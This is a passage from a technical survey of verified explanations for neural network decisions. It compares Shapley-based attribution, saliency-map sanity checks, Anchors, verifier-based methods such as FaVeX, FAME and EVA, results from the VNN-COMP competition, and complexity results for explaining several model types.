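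*From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) relates such scores to measures of voting power. A sufficient set resembles a winning coalition, and a feature's score is the share of all orderings of the features in which adding it turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Létoffé and colleagues prove that the scores are identical if one instead counts the sets of features that can change the decision.

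The researchers tested the milder correction on six decision trees with 112 inputs in total. The ordinary SHAP program ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 inputs, and the corrected version never did. The trees came from their own earlier collection of problem cases, so 43 out of 112 doesn't indicate a typical error rate.

The corrected scores are harder to compute than ordinary SHAP scores. Each value requires a proof that a set of features is sufficient, and there are exponentially many sets. The deletion algorithm sends the same kind of query to a verifier. The corrected scores are NP-hard to compute even for some kinds of logical circuit whose ordinary SHAP scores are quick to compute. A program called nuSHAP therefore samples the orders in which features are added. For complex models, it also tests sufficiency only against a sample of inputs, which removes the guarantee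 that motivated the correction.

On handwritten digits, nuSHAP took 49 seconds on average and SHAP took 281. Their lists of the top five pixels had almost nothing in common. Létoffé and colleagues conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the two programs, but their results vary by dataset. On a well-known dataset of iris flowers, the average overlap was 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. Low overlap shows that the rankings differ, but it doesn't show which one helps a user more.

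The corrected scores agree with relevance because their designers required them to. They also always add up to 1, so they can't show whether a prediction is far above the average or close to it. A user who wants to know why a predicted price is unusually high loses information that SHAP provides.

### When scores can do no better than a guess

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a broader result about attribution methods that are complete and linear. For moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, the scores from these methods can fail to improve on random guessing about how the model behaves. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, such as the average output. It is linear if its scores for a sum of simpler models are the sums of its scores for those models.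 SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

Suppose a model has one feature, x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and we want to know whether a small increase from x = 0.5 raises or lowers the output. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its score to equal the output at 0.5 minus the average output. That score is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 both for y = x, where the increase raises the output, and for y = 1 − x, where it lowers the output.

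The two models respond in opposite ways, but anyone who sees only the score has to guess the same way for both. If they guess "rises" with probability p, they are right with probability p for the first model and 1 − p for the second, the same as if they had tossed a coin with that bias. The same problem occurs at other score values. For example, lowering both models' outputs for inputs far from 0.5 until the averages fall to 0.3 makes both scores 0.2, without changing either model near 0.5. The example extends to more features because SHAP is linear, so in a model that is a sum of one-feature terms, each feature's score depends only on its own term.

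The example also shows why the theorem requires a rich class of models, which can bend elsewhere while staying the same near the input. If the model must be a straight line, y = wx + b, its score at x = 0.8 is 0.3w, so the sign of the score shows whether y rises or falls as x increases.

The result concerns the worst case, and importance scores may be less misleading for a network trained on real data. It also doesn't apply to a plain gradient, which isn't complete and gives the correct direction in this example. Running the model at 0.5 and 0.51 answers the question directly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach of defining the task first and then evaluating the model repeatedly. A verifier goes further by covering every input in a region.

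*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, which applies when two features carry nearly the same information. Two equally accurate models may each rely on a different one of the two. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then differ between the models, so it can't also be stable unless it leaves the two features unranked. Verification doesn't avoid this problem, since a proof about one network doesn't carry over to another.

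### Maps that hardly depended on the network

Some methods for explaining image classifiers failed a much simpler test. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the saliency maps before and after. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, stayed nearly the same. They still outlined the object, much as an edge detector would, although the network could no longer recognise it.

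A sensible-looking map was therefore poor evidence that it described the network. Researchers have also used numerical tests, such as covering the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how quickly the network's confidence drops. *Don't Lie to Me!*, by Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, describes a bias in these tests. Covering a grey pixel with grey has no effect, so the test underestimates that pixel's importance.

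Newer tests hold the important pixels fixed and search for small changes to the others that alter the decision. This comes close to the definition of a sufficient explanation, but the search normally uses adversarial attacks, which don't cover every possible change, so failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. This is true even though some methods run more than 50,000 attacks to produce one explanation.

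### Rules that hold for most samples

Anchors, a tool published by the developers of LIME in 2018, has the same weakness. It returns a set of features meant to fix the decision, as a sufficient explanation does, but it tests each set on sampled inputs and accepts the set if the decision stays the same often enough.

Suppose the smoke alarm sounds only when y exceeds 0.7. The alarm region is then a triangle that covers 4.5% of the square. A sampling method with a 95% target could accept the empty set as an explanation at (0.2, 0.2), which is in effect a claim that the alarm stays silent whatever the sensors read. A verifier would reject this claim and return a witness such as (1, 1).

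*Explainability is Not a Game* warns that rules from Anchors may be unsound. How often they fail a verifier's check depends on the target, the distribution of the samples and how rare the exceptions are. A rule with one exception in a billion inputs fails just like a rule that is wrong for 5% of them, so the share of failed rules alone doesn't show how misleading they are. For a user who wants a rule of thumb, a two-feature rule that holds for 95% of inputs may be more useful than a guaranteed rule with 200 features, as long as the user doesn't treat it as guaranteed.

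Taking more samples can't cover every case for images. Fel and colleagues note that LIME would need more than 10^19 samples to try every combination of segments in a picture divided into 64 segments.

### Importance scores from verified bounds

Fel and colleagues propose a compromise called EVA, which uses linear bounds to calculate importance scores. For a given region of inputs, it computes an upper limit on how far any rival label's score could rise above the current label's. It then fixes one group of pixels and computes the limit again. The group's importance is how much the limit falls.

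In Huang and Marques-Silva's three-feature classifier, the margin of 2 can fall by 2.7 if each feature can change by 0.45 from (1, 1, 1), so the rival class can get ahead by 0.7.

| Fixed feature | Rival's greatest lead | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.7 | – |
| x1 | −1.1 | 1.8 |
| x2 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| x3 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

These scores rank the features. One of the limits also proves that x1 alone is a sufficient explanation, because the rival class's score can't reach the predicted class's when x1 is fixed. An ordinary attribution score doesn't prove sufficiency.

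The guarantee covers each limit but not the difference between them. In a deep network, both limits may be too high by different amounts, so a group of pixels could receive too large or too small a score. On handwritten digits, more precise bounds improved EVA's fidelity, which measures how well the scores predict the effect of changing groups of pixels. Fidelity was 0.22 with the loosest bounds and 0.43 with the most precise combination, compared with 0.38 for a plain gradient map.

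The researchers used VGG-16, a large network, for ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs. Calculating bounds for the whole network was impractical, so they sampled altered images to estimate the range of each neuron in a late layer and calculated bounds only from there to the output. Samples can miss extreme values, so this version no longer guarantees anything about the original image. The table compares EVA with a gradient map; RISE, which covers random parts of the image; and Greedy-AS, which uses adversarial attacks.

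| Method | Digits: deletion (lower is better) | Digits: fidelity (higher is better) | Digits: seconds per image | ImageNet: deletion | ImageNet: fidelity | ImageNet: seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.193 | 0.378 | 0.0001 | 0.057 | 0.035 | 0.004 |
| RISE | 0.248 | 0.133 | 0.005 | 0.074 | 0.154 | 12 |
| Greedy-AS | 0.260 | 0.110 | 0.67 | 0.088 | 0.023 | 1,800 |
| EVA | 0.089 | 0.428 | 0.003 | 0.070 | 0.048 | 65 |

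On images of digits, where the bounds cover the whole network, EVA had the best results in both tests. On ImageNet it lost most of this advantage and took about 18,000 times as long as the gradient map. Both tests also alter pixels, which introduces the kinds of bias that Fel and colleagues criticise.

EVA can also explain why the network didn't choose a particular label. For a handwritten 4 and the target label 9, it calculates separate scores for adding and removing ink, which show where each kind of change would most move the network toward answering 9.

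### What attribution does better

Attribution is still much faster than proof. In Fel and colleagues' tests, a gradient map for a digit took about a tenth of a millisecond, whereas VeriX+ took 28 seconds to explain a decision by another small digit network. At those speeds, computing gradient maps for 10,000 decisions to look for odd patterns would take seconds, while computing verified explanations would take more than three days.

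Attribution methods such as gradient maps are also practical for models that are too large to verify. Bassan writes in *Formal XAI* that verifiers in 2023 to 2025 could handle about ten million neurons but still can't be applied to state-of-the-art models.

A gradient map also requires no region, so the user doesn't have to choose an epsilon. SHAP and LIME depend on similar choices, but their software usually comes with defaults. The defaults make these methods easier to use, but users are also more likely to overlook the choice.

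Relevance is all or nothing, so unlike a graded score, it doesn't distinguish between relevant pixels. If any 10 of 20 pixels are enough to guarantee a decision, all 20 are relevant. A pixel that belongs to only one of thousands of explanations counts as relevant, just like a pixel that belongs to all of them. The corrected Shapley scores can separate these cases, but computing them takes a great many queries.

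The two approaches can be used together. VeriX+ by Wu and colleagues, for example, combines a quick ranking of the pixels with a verifier. An engineer can also start from an ordinary attribution map. If the map gives low scores to the trees behind a road sign, a single verifier query can determine whether any permitted change to those pixels alters the label.

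## Image classifiers so large that the verifier runs out of time

A verifier can usually settle a query about a few pixels if the network is small. On larger networks it often reaches its time limit and returns "unknown". *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) reports such timeouts on a convolutional classifier of handwritten digits with about 230,000 ReLUs. Its developers had trained it so that verifiers could prove its decisions robust. De Palma and colleagues let each pixel change by up to a quarter of the brightness range and gave the verifier 60 seconds per query.

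The deletion algorithm frees a pixel only after the verifier proves that doing so can't change the decision, so every "unknown" result leaves a pixel in the explanation. After about four hours of computing per image, the average explanation contained 452 of the 784 pixels, and the verifier hadn't found a witness for any of them. A reader can't tell whether a pixel affects the decision or the verifier ran out of time.

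### Keeping the unknown features free

De Palma and colleagues propose sorting the features into three groups: those the verifier proved irrelevant, those for which it found a witness, and those it could not settle. The standard algorithm fixes an unsettled feature again, while their program, FaVeX, lets it keep varying in all later queries.

A small network trained on breast-cancer data illustrates the difference. Each patient has nine features, and epsilon is 0.6. Both versions go through the features in order.

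| Feature | Unsettled features fixed again | Unsettled features kept free |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | proved irrelevant | proved irrelevant |
| 6 | witness | witness |
| 7 | time limit reached | time limit reached |
| 8 | proved irrelevant | witness |
| 9 | time limit reached | witness |

The two algorithms get different results for feature 8. In the standard algorithm, the verifier checks whether changes to features 1 to 5 and 8 can alter the decision, and proves that they can't. FaVeX also lets feature 7 vary, and in this larger region the verifier finds an input that changes the decision. The standard explanation consists of features 6, 7 and 9, without distinguishing between them. FaVeX's explanation also includes feature 8, but marks only feature 7 as unknown.

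Each standard query covers a region with only one more free pixel than a region the verifier has already proved safe. Any witness in it probably lies in a small corner where many pixels take extreme values at once. Leaving more of the unsettled pixels free enlarges the region until witnesses become easy to find, and finding one saves time by ending the query early.

| Digit network | Unsettled pixels | Pixels in explanation | With a witness | Unknown | Seconds per image |
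|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 ReLUs | fixed again | 248 | 0 | 248 | 2,690 |
| 25,000 ReLUs | kept free | 255 | 160 | 94 | 613 |
| 230,000 ReLUs | fixed again | 452 | 0 | 452 | 14,318 |
| 230,000 ReLUs | kept free | 457 | 207 | 249 | 4,447 |

These are averages over ten images for the smaller network and only three for the larger one. In one picture, the pixels with witnesses covered a small part of the image and suggested how the digit could turn into another.

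However, a witness proves less here than in the standard algorithm, where the verifier has already proved that the other free features can't alter the decision on their own, so the new feature must contribute to the change. That proof is missing when one of the free features is unsettled. De Palma and colleagues treat features with witnesses as more important than unknown ones, but their own example contradicts this. In the standard run, the verifier proved that feature 8 can't alter the decision as long as feature 7 stays fixed. Every witness found for feature 8 must therefore change feature 7, which is the one marked as less important. The example also violates their definition, which requires that the verifier be unable to prove any further feature irrelevant alongside the proved ones.

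Such cases seem uncommon, because keeping the unsettled pixels free enlarged the explanations by less than 3%. But the order of the pixels matters even more than before, because after the first "unknown", any further proof would have to cover a region larger than the one the verifier just failed to settle. The program therefore has to free nearly all the irrelevant pixels before that point.

### Three ways to save time

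To speed up the search, FaVeX first tests pixels in batches and halves a batch when the proof fails, as VeriX+ does, but it gives these queries only a tenth of the usual time limit. Once it fails to free a single pixel, it tests the remaining pixels one at a time. By then most of them belong in the explanation, so queries about whole batches would nearly always fail.

It also reuses the branches from earlier queries. In the breast-cancer example, the verifier proved features 1 to 5 and 8 harmless by splitting the query at one ReLU and then splitting one of the halves at a second ReLU. The next query, which also frees feature 9, can start from the resulting three pieces. The verifier still has to calculate new bounds for each piece, but it doesn't have to choose the splits again.

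Finally, FaVeX narrows the search for witnesses. It starts with the input where the previous search came closest to a different decision, keeps that input's values, and varies only the newly freed pixel, trying 128 starting points at once on a graphics processor. This search is promising even though it covers only a very small part of the region.

The next table shows the results as these changes are added one at a time. The road-sign network has 100 ReLUs, and its column gives times for standard explanations. For the digit networks, the unsettled pixels stay free.

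| Program | Road signs: seconds | Digits, 25,000 ReLUs: seconds | Witnesses | Digits, 230,000 ReLUs: seconds | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel at a time | 688 | 1,165 | 129 | 7,980 | 142 |
| Batches throughout | 477 | 1,027 | 134 | 9,165 | 148 |
| With reused branches | 275 | 1,041 | 135 | 9,116 | 151 |
| With narrowed search too | 55 | 728 | 158 | 5,407 | 196 |
| FaVeX, which also stops using batches | 30 | 613 | 160 | 4,447 | 207 |

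Reusing branches nearly halved the time for the road-sign network but made almost no difference for the digit networks. De Palma and colleagues' explanation is that the digit networks have so many ReLUs that a split which helped with one query is unlikely to help with the next. The narrowed search was the most useful change on the largest network, where it cut the time by about 40% and found 45 more witnesses per image.

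FaVeX also orders the pixels by how much each one could reduce the chosen label's lead over its closest rival, whereas VeriX+ uses only the chosen label's own score. FaVeX's order did not help on the digits, where the average explanation for the largest network had 457 pixels, compared with 429 using the VeriX+ order.

### Freeing many pixels with one calculation

Even with these changes, the program sends the verifier hundreds of queries for each image. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of these queries by using linear bounds to free many pixels at once.

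For each rival label, the bounds provide a linear function of the pixels that is never lower than the rival's lead over the current label. At the original image, the function should be negative; otherwise the bounds are too loose to prove anything. Let bᵢ be its value there for rival i, and let cᵢⱼ be the most that pixel j can add to it. The program can free a whole set of pixels A if, for every rival i,

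bᵢ + (the sum of cᵢⱼ over all pixels j in A) ≤ 0.

The sum covers the worst case in which all these pixels change together, so the program doesn't free pixels that are harmless only when changed one at a time.

Choosing the largest such set is a knapsack problem, in which each rival has a capacity of −bᵢ and each pixel uses up part of every capacity. An example in the paper has two rivals and three pixels, here called A, B and C.

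| Pixel | Cost against rival 1 (budget 10) | Cost against rival 2 (budget 20) | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| B | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| C | 3 | 3 | 30% |

The program first frees C, the pixel with the smallest share in the last column, and then A. Together they use 5 of the first budget and 11 of the second. Freeing B as well would raise the first total to 12, which is over budget, so B stays fixed. This simple rule is about ten times as fast as an exact solver in a single round, and its explanations were less than nine pixels larger on average.

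The bounds are loose if every pixel can vary, so FAME calculates them for a smaller region in which any m pixels, but no more, can change. These bounds hold for any batch of up to m pixels. After freeing a batch, FAME recalculates the bounds with those pixels free and tries to free another batch. It tests the last pixels one at a time with the same bounds.

The resulting explanation is sufficient but may not be minimal, because a more precise verifier might free more pixels. Boumazouza and colleagues therefore also ran VeriX+ on FAME's results.

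| Network | VeriX+ alone: pixels | Seconds | FAME: pixels | Seconds | FAME, then VeriX+: pixels | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 14 | 225 | 9 | 224 | 14 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 57 | 122 | 6 | 114 | 34 |
| Road signs, fully connected | 313 | 56 | 333 | 5 | 333 | 9 |
| Road signs, convolutional | 338 | 185 | 322 | 7 | 322 | 138 |

FAME was faster on all four networks and gave smaller explanations on three, but on the fully connected road-sign network its explanations were about 20 pixels larger. Boumazouza and colleagues explain that where the batches fail, FAME relies on linear bounds, which prove less than the exact verifier in VeriX+. If that were the cause, VeriX+ should have been able to free the extra pixels afterwards, but it removed less than a tenth of a pixel on average. More likely, FAME freed a different selection of pixels and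 reached an explanation that was larger but still nearly minimal. Explanations after a single round of FAME averaged only 243 pixels on this network, which is puzzling because further rounds should only shrink them.

These networks are small, and the two fully connected ones have only 20 ReLUs each. A harder test used a residual network, in which some connections skip layers, to classify colour photographs of 1,024 pixels. Each colour value could change by up to 2 levels out of 255. VeriX+ consistently ran out of time or memory. A single round of FAME freed 5.5 pixels on average, and repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes. The paper reports an average of only 241 freed pixels for the full procedure. The procedure's final step can only free more pixels, so the two averages probably cover different images. With either average, more than half of the pixels remain in the explanation.

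### Explaining a smaller network first

Another option is to shrink the network instead of reducing the number of queries. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) do this in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* by merging neurons that behave similarly within the region and explaining the smaller network. Because merging loses information, the smaller network outputs a range for each label instead of a single score. The range always contains the original network's score, so if the chosen label's lowest value is above every other label's highest value, the explanation is sufficient for the original network too.

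Their toy network has three features between 0 and 1, three hidden neurons and two labels. For the input (0, 1, 1), label 1 scores 15 and label 2 scores 46, so the output is label 2. Suppose features 2 and 3 stay fixed at 1 and feature 1 can vary. Two of the hidden neurons then take values from 3 to 5 and the third from 6 to 7. Label 1's score is the sum of these values with weights 2, 1 and 1, so it lies between 15 and 22. Label 2's score is at least 46, so the output is label 2 for every value of feature 1, and features 2 and 3 are a sufficient explanation.

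Merging all three neurons gives one neuron with values from 3 to 7. Label 1's weights add up to 4, so its range widens to between 12 and 28. Label 2 now ranges from 31 to 59. The ranges still don't overlap, so the smaller network is enough to prove the explanation sufficient.

If only feature 3 is fixed, the merged network gives 4 to 28 for label 1 and 17 to 59 for label 2. These ranges overlap, so the program can't conclude anything about the original network. It then refines the merged network by separating the third neuron from the other two. The ranges narrow to 8–22 and 37–55, which no longer overlap, so feature 3 alone is sufficient.

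The full algorithm tries to free one feature at a time. When the proof fails on the merged network, the algorithm runs the original network on the input that caused the failure. If the decision changes, the input is a witness and the feature stays in the explanation. Otherwise the failure may be due to the merging, so the algorithm splits some neurons and tries the proof again, returning to the original network if necessary. Without a time limit, it returns the same explanation as the ordinary deletion algorithm.

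| Images | Original network: seconds | Merging and refining: seconds | Time limit | Original network: pixels at the limit | Merging and refining: pixels at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 208 | 122 | 100 s | 409 | 204 |
| Small colour photographs | 1,838 | 1,181 | 1,000 s | 449 | 308 |
| Road signs | 23,504 | 10,235 | 10,000 s | 502 | 231 |

Merging more neurons makes a network faster to verify but less precise. When Bassan and colleagues kept the size of the digit network constant throughout, explanations at the time limit averaged 507 pixels with 10% of the neurons, because the network was too imprecise to prove much, and 373 pixels with 90%, because it was too slow. The average with 50% was 286 pixels. When they refined the network as needed instead, the average was 204 pixels.

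They suggest that watching the explanation shrink from one level to the next also gives users deeper insight into the prediction. This is doubtful, since a pixel can appear at a coarse level just because merging made the ranges too wide. The intermediate explanations are still useful because each one is already sufficient, so a user can stop whenever it is small enough.

Bassan and colleagues also checked how often sampling produces a sufficient explanation. Rules from Anchors passed the verifier's test for 25% of digits, 17% of road signs and 3% of photographs. Those from a similar tool, SIS, passed less often. Anchors took about a second or less per image.

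### What verifiers can settle

The annual verifier competition shows more broadly which networks verifiers can handle. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven tools and 25 sets of queries. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets. Alpha-beta-CROWN won both years. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main part of the competition, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 witnesses. Vibecheck, which its developers had built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

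The networks varied enormously in size, as this selection from Ladner and colleagues shows.

| Network | Parameters | Input values | Queries | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 20 s |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 2 min |
| Vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s |
| Residual networks, 100 types of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s |
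| Residual network, 200 types of object | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 100 s |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 20 min |

Alpha-beta-CROWN left 209 queries open in total, so it settled at least 391 of the 600 queries about the vision transformers and residual networks in the table, or nearly two thirds. Progress is easier to see on ACAS Xu, where some of these checks took days in 2017 and the limit is now under two minutes per query.

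The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its queries let only one pixel change. The vision transformers are thousands of times smaller than those typically used in practice, because their designers cut them to two or three layers to make verification possible. One set of queries contains pairs of networks that compute the same function, but one network in each pair is harder to verify because it has extra ReLUs that can switch between zero and nonzero outputs within the region.

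Many of the queries were also fairly easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, looks for witnesses with an adversarial attack and then calculates linear bounds, first a quick version and then a tighter one, without splitting. It settled 1,551 queries, almost half the total.

The competition includes networks with the same layout as the 230,000-ReLU digit classifier, but trained on small photographs. Before choosing the competition queries, the person who proposed these networks ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 images for each of six of them, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. The verifier failed to settle 5% of these 60,000 queries, with rates from about 1% to 14% across the six networks. In two of the three pairs of networks, it timed out clearly more often on the wider network than on the narrower one.

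Verifiers can therefore settle most single queries about networks of this kind, yet an explanation for one image can contain hundreds of unknowns. The deletion algorithm causes much of this difference because it keeps enlarging the region until a proof fails, so it spends most of its time on queries close to the limit of what the verifier can prove. De Palma and colleagues also allowed larger changes than the networks' developers had trained for. On photographs, the training covered changes of 2 brightness levels out of 255, while the explanations for the largest network allowed 16.

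### When rounding decides whether a witness counts

For some inputs, the result of checking a witness depends on the computer, even though a witness should be the easiest answer to check. In the 2025 competition, some tools reported outputs that differed from what the organisers' reference software produced for the same input. Kaulen and colleagues therefore ignored the reported outputs and reran every submitted input themselves.

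Such differences arise because computers round after each calculation, so the order of additions can change the sum. In the 32-bit format common in machine learning, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. Sums inside a network are rarely so extreme, but each can contain thousands of terms, and a graphics processor may add them in a different order from an ordinary processor. If two labels' scores differ by 0.00001, which one is higher can depend on the machine running the network.

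Ladner and colleagues (2026) checked witnesses in a fixed software environment, which makes each result reproducible. For an engineer, though, the most relevant machine is probably the one that will run the network in the finished product.

If rounding makes the program accept a borderline witness that isn't valid in exact arithmetic, the explanation keeps an unnecessary pixel but is still sufficient. If rounding leads to a false proof, the program frees a pixel that can change the decision, and the explanation is no longer guaranteed to be sufficient. Some tools protect against false proofs of this kind. PyRAT, which came third in both years, accounts for rounding errors when it runs on an ordinary processor.

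Programming errors can also produce false proofs, and the competition tests for them. One set of queries has hidden witnesses that common attacks struggle to find, so any proof reported there is false. Another set consists of networks translated from logic puzzles with known answers. Across the main part of the competition, the organisers recorded one incorrect result or missing witness for alpha-beta-CROWN, 58 for nnenum and 94 for NeuralSAT. These counts don't separate false proofs from faulty witnesses. An explanation of a digit can depend on hundreds of answers, so even a verifier that is wrong once in 3,000 queries could fairly often get at least one of them wrong.

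## Networks built or compiled so that the questions are cheap to answer

The methods described so far are meant to speed up verification of a network that is already trained. Before training, an engineer can instead choose a kind of model whose decisions are easier to explain with a proof. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harder the questions are to answer for an ordinary network and how much less accurate the simpler model is.

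### How hard each question is

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares decision trees, perceptrons and ordinary ReLU networks, all with yes-or-no features and outputs. A decision tree tests one feature after another until it reaches a leaf with the output. A perceptron adds up weighted features and outputs yes if the sum reaches a threshold.

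| Question | Decision tree | Perceptron | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features sufficient? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Can changing at most k features alter the decision? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | NP-complete | fast | Σ2P-complete |
| How many inputs with these values get a yes? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

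"Fast" means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. A yes to an NP-complete question, such as a single verifier query, can be checked fast, and so can a no to a coNP-complete question. When the coNP-complete question is whether a set of features is sufficient, an input that changes the decision proves that the answer is no.

Finding the smallest sufficient set in a ReLU network is even harder. It requires a search through sets of features and, for each set, a verifier query that searches for inputs that might change the decision. Problems of this form make up the class Σ2P, and a problem is Σ2P-hard if it is at least as hard as all of them. Under standard assumptions, finding the smallest set would take exponentially many queries in the worst case, even if the verifier answered each one instantly.

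The deletion algorithm finds a minimal explanation without searching through sets of features, so it needs only 50 queries for 50 features. To show that an explanation of 11 features is minimum, a program has to rule out all of the roughly 10 billion sets of 10.

A decision tree shows the same difference on a smaller scale. To find the smallest change that alters a decision, a program counts the tests the input fails on the path to each leaf with the other output, and takes the lowest count. A set of features is sufficient if it includes a feature from at least one failed test on each of those paths, which is also quick to check. But finding the smallest sufficient set is a hitting-set problem, like the search for minimum explanations of images, and is NP-complete even for trees.

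Barceló and colleagues call one kind of model more interpretable than another if such questions are easier to answer for it. They don't claim that this is the right notion of interpretability. A decision tree with thousands of leaves can be fast to query but impossible for a person to read.

Weakening the requirement on an explanation, so that the decision only probably stays the same, can make even minimal explanations hard to find. Suppose two features each take the values 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and a classifier outputs yes if both are 1 or neither is. For the input (1, 1), fixing both features guarantees a yes, fixing only one gives a yes in a third of cases, and fixing neither gives a yes in five ninths. If the target is 50%, the deletion algorithm stops at the full set, although the empty set also meets the target.

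Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, treat sufficient and contrastive explanations of this kind as one optimisation problem. For a single decision, finding even a minimal sufficient set is NP-hard for a decision tree. Averaging the probability over all inputs makes the problem easier, because adding a feature then never lowers the average. In the example, the average rises from 51% with no features to 56% with one and 100% with both. The deletion algorithm therefore works again. With a fixed dataset, it takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including a neural network. The resulting explanation describes what the model relies on in general rather than why it made one decision, and its guarantee covers only the inputs in the dataset.

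### A sum of small networks

Among the three models, only the perceptron has a minimum sufficient explanation that is fast to compute, because each feature adds its own amount to the sum. A neural additive model keeps this structure but replaces each weighted feature with a small network:

score = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fn(xn).

The model outputs yes if the score is at least 0. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, use the sum to find minimum explanations. A feature's maximum drop is the most that its own function can fall when the feature varies within the permitted region. This drop doesn't depend on the other features, so a group of features can vary together without changing a yes exactly when their maximum drops add up to no more than the score.

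The order matters for the same reason as in Huang and Marques-Silva's three-feature classifier, where first freeing the feature that used the most budget left two features in the explanation instead of one. In an additive model, the score serves as the budget. Freeing the features that use the least of it first always gives a minimum explanation, because replacing a freed feature with one that uses less never increases the total used.

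The program has to order the features by how far each can lower the model's output, without knowing the exact amounts. For each small network, it starts with a range that contains the network's lowest output and uses a verifier to check whether the output ever falls below the middle of that range. Each check halves the range, and the program stops once the ranges of possible decreases for different features no longer overlap. It then uses binary search to find how many of the features with the smallest decreases can vary together. With 32 features, this search takes about five queries to the whole model, although there are more than 4 billion possible sets of features.

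The researchers describe the number of queries as logarithmic, but they count queries that run in parallel as one step. The ranking needs a separate series of queries for every feature, so the total work still grows with the number of features. Features with nearly equal costs also take longer to separate. In the worst case, the number of queries grows in proportion to the size of the model's description, which is far slower than exponential growth.

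The next table compares this method with the deletion algorithm, using alpha-beta-CROWN as the verifier for both.

| Data | Minimum: features | Seconds | Deletion, listed order: features | Seconds | Deletion, sensitivity order: features | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 | 36 | 16.6 | 635 | 16.3 | 637 |
| CREDIT | 3.8 | 133 | 12.4 | 474 | 3.8 | 408 |
| HELOC (home loans) | 5.6 | 318 | 15.6 | 146 | 9.5 | 250 |

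On the breast-cancer data, the minimum explanation was about a quarter as long and took a small fraction of the time to compute. On CREDIT, the deletion algorithm's explanations were already almost as small as the minimum when it used a good order, so the main gains were speed and the proof that no smaller set exists. On HELOC, the new method was slower than both alternatives.

People usually interpret additive models by plotting each function as a curve from sampled points. To test whether samples are enough, Bassan and colleagues replaced every verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took 5 to 7 seconds per explanation, but the verifier confirmed only 31% of the resulting explanations for CREDIT and 25% for HELOC. A narrow dip between two samples can make an explanation false even when the plotted curve looks smooth.

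### When features interact

A sum of one-feature functions can't represent a rule such as "a high income matters only for applicants with debts". In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) studied models whose small networks can each take several features. They prove that finding a minimum sufficient explanation becomes Σ2P-hard again, as for an ordinary network, even when the number of features per small network is kept below some fixed limit. The theorem doesn't establish that the problem is this hard when each small network takes at most two features.

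The ranking fails because the effect of varying one feature on the score now depends on the other features. Two components may also share a feature, so that changing it raises one component and lowers the other. In their example, the input has three binary features set to (1, 0, 1), and the score is the sum of one function of x1 and x2 and another of x2 and x3, with only x2 allowed to vary.

| Value of x2 | First function | Second function | Score |
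|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The score is positive whether x2 is 0 or 1, so x1 and x3 are a sufficient explanation. But adding up the worst case of each function gives −4, which the score can't reach because x2 would have to be 0 and 1 at once.

Refaeli and colleagues get around the hardness in two ways. One is to require an explanation to hold for even such impossible combinations, a condition they call strong sufficiency. Each component then has a penalty for every subset of its features that might vary, and an optimisation program chooses the smallest set that keeps the penalties within the limit. The number of rounds grows linearly with the size of the model. The result is always sufficient, but a smaller ordinary explanation may exist, as the example shows.

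The other way is to limit which features interact. If features interact only within separate groups, the program can treat each group as one component. No feature then belongs to two components, so the impossible combinations disappear and the program finds a true minimum. The computation for each group grows exponentially with the group's size, so the groups have to stay small.

The researchers tested both approaches on nine datasets, with models that include interactions between pairs of features. The table lists some results for small groups, with explanation size as a percentage of all features.

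| Data | Minimum: size | Seconds | Deletion, sensitivity order: size | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 21% | 710 | 62% | 3,216 |
| German credit | 31% | 216 | 55% | 1,620 |
| Heart disease | 19% | 183 | 25% | 1,445 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 20% | 40 | 24% | 168 |
| California housing | 15.7% | 50 | 15.8% | 10 |

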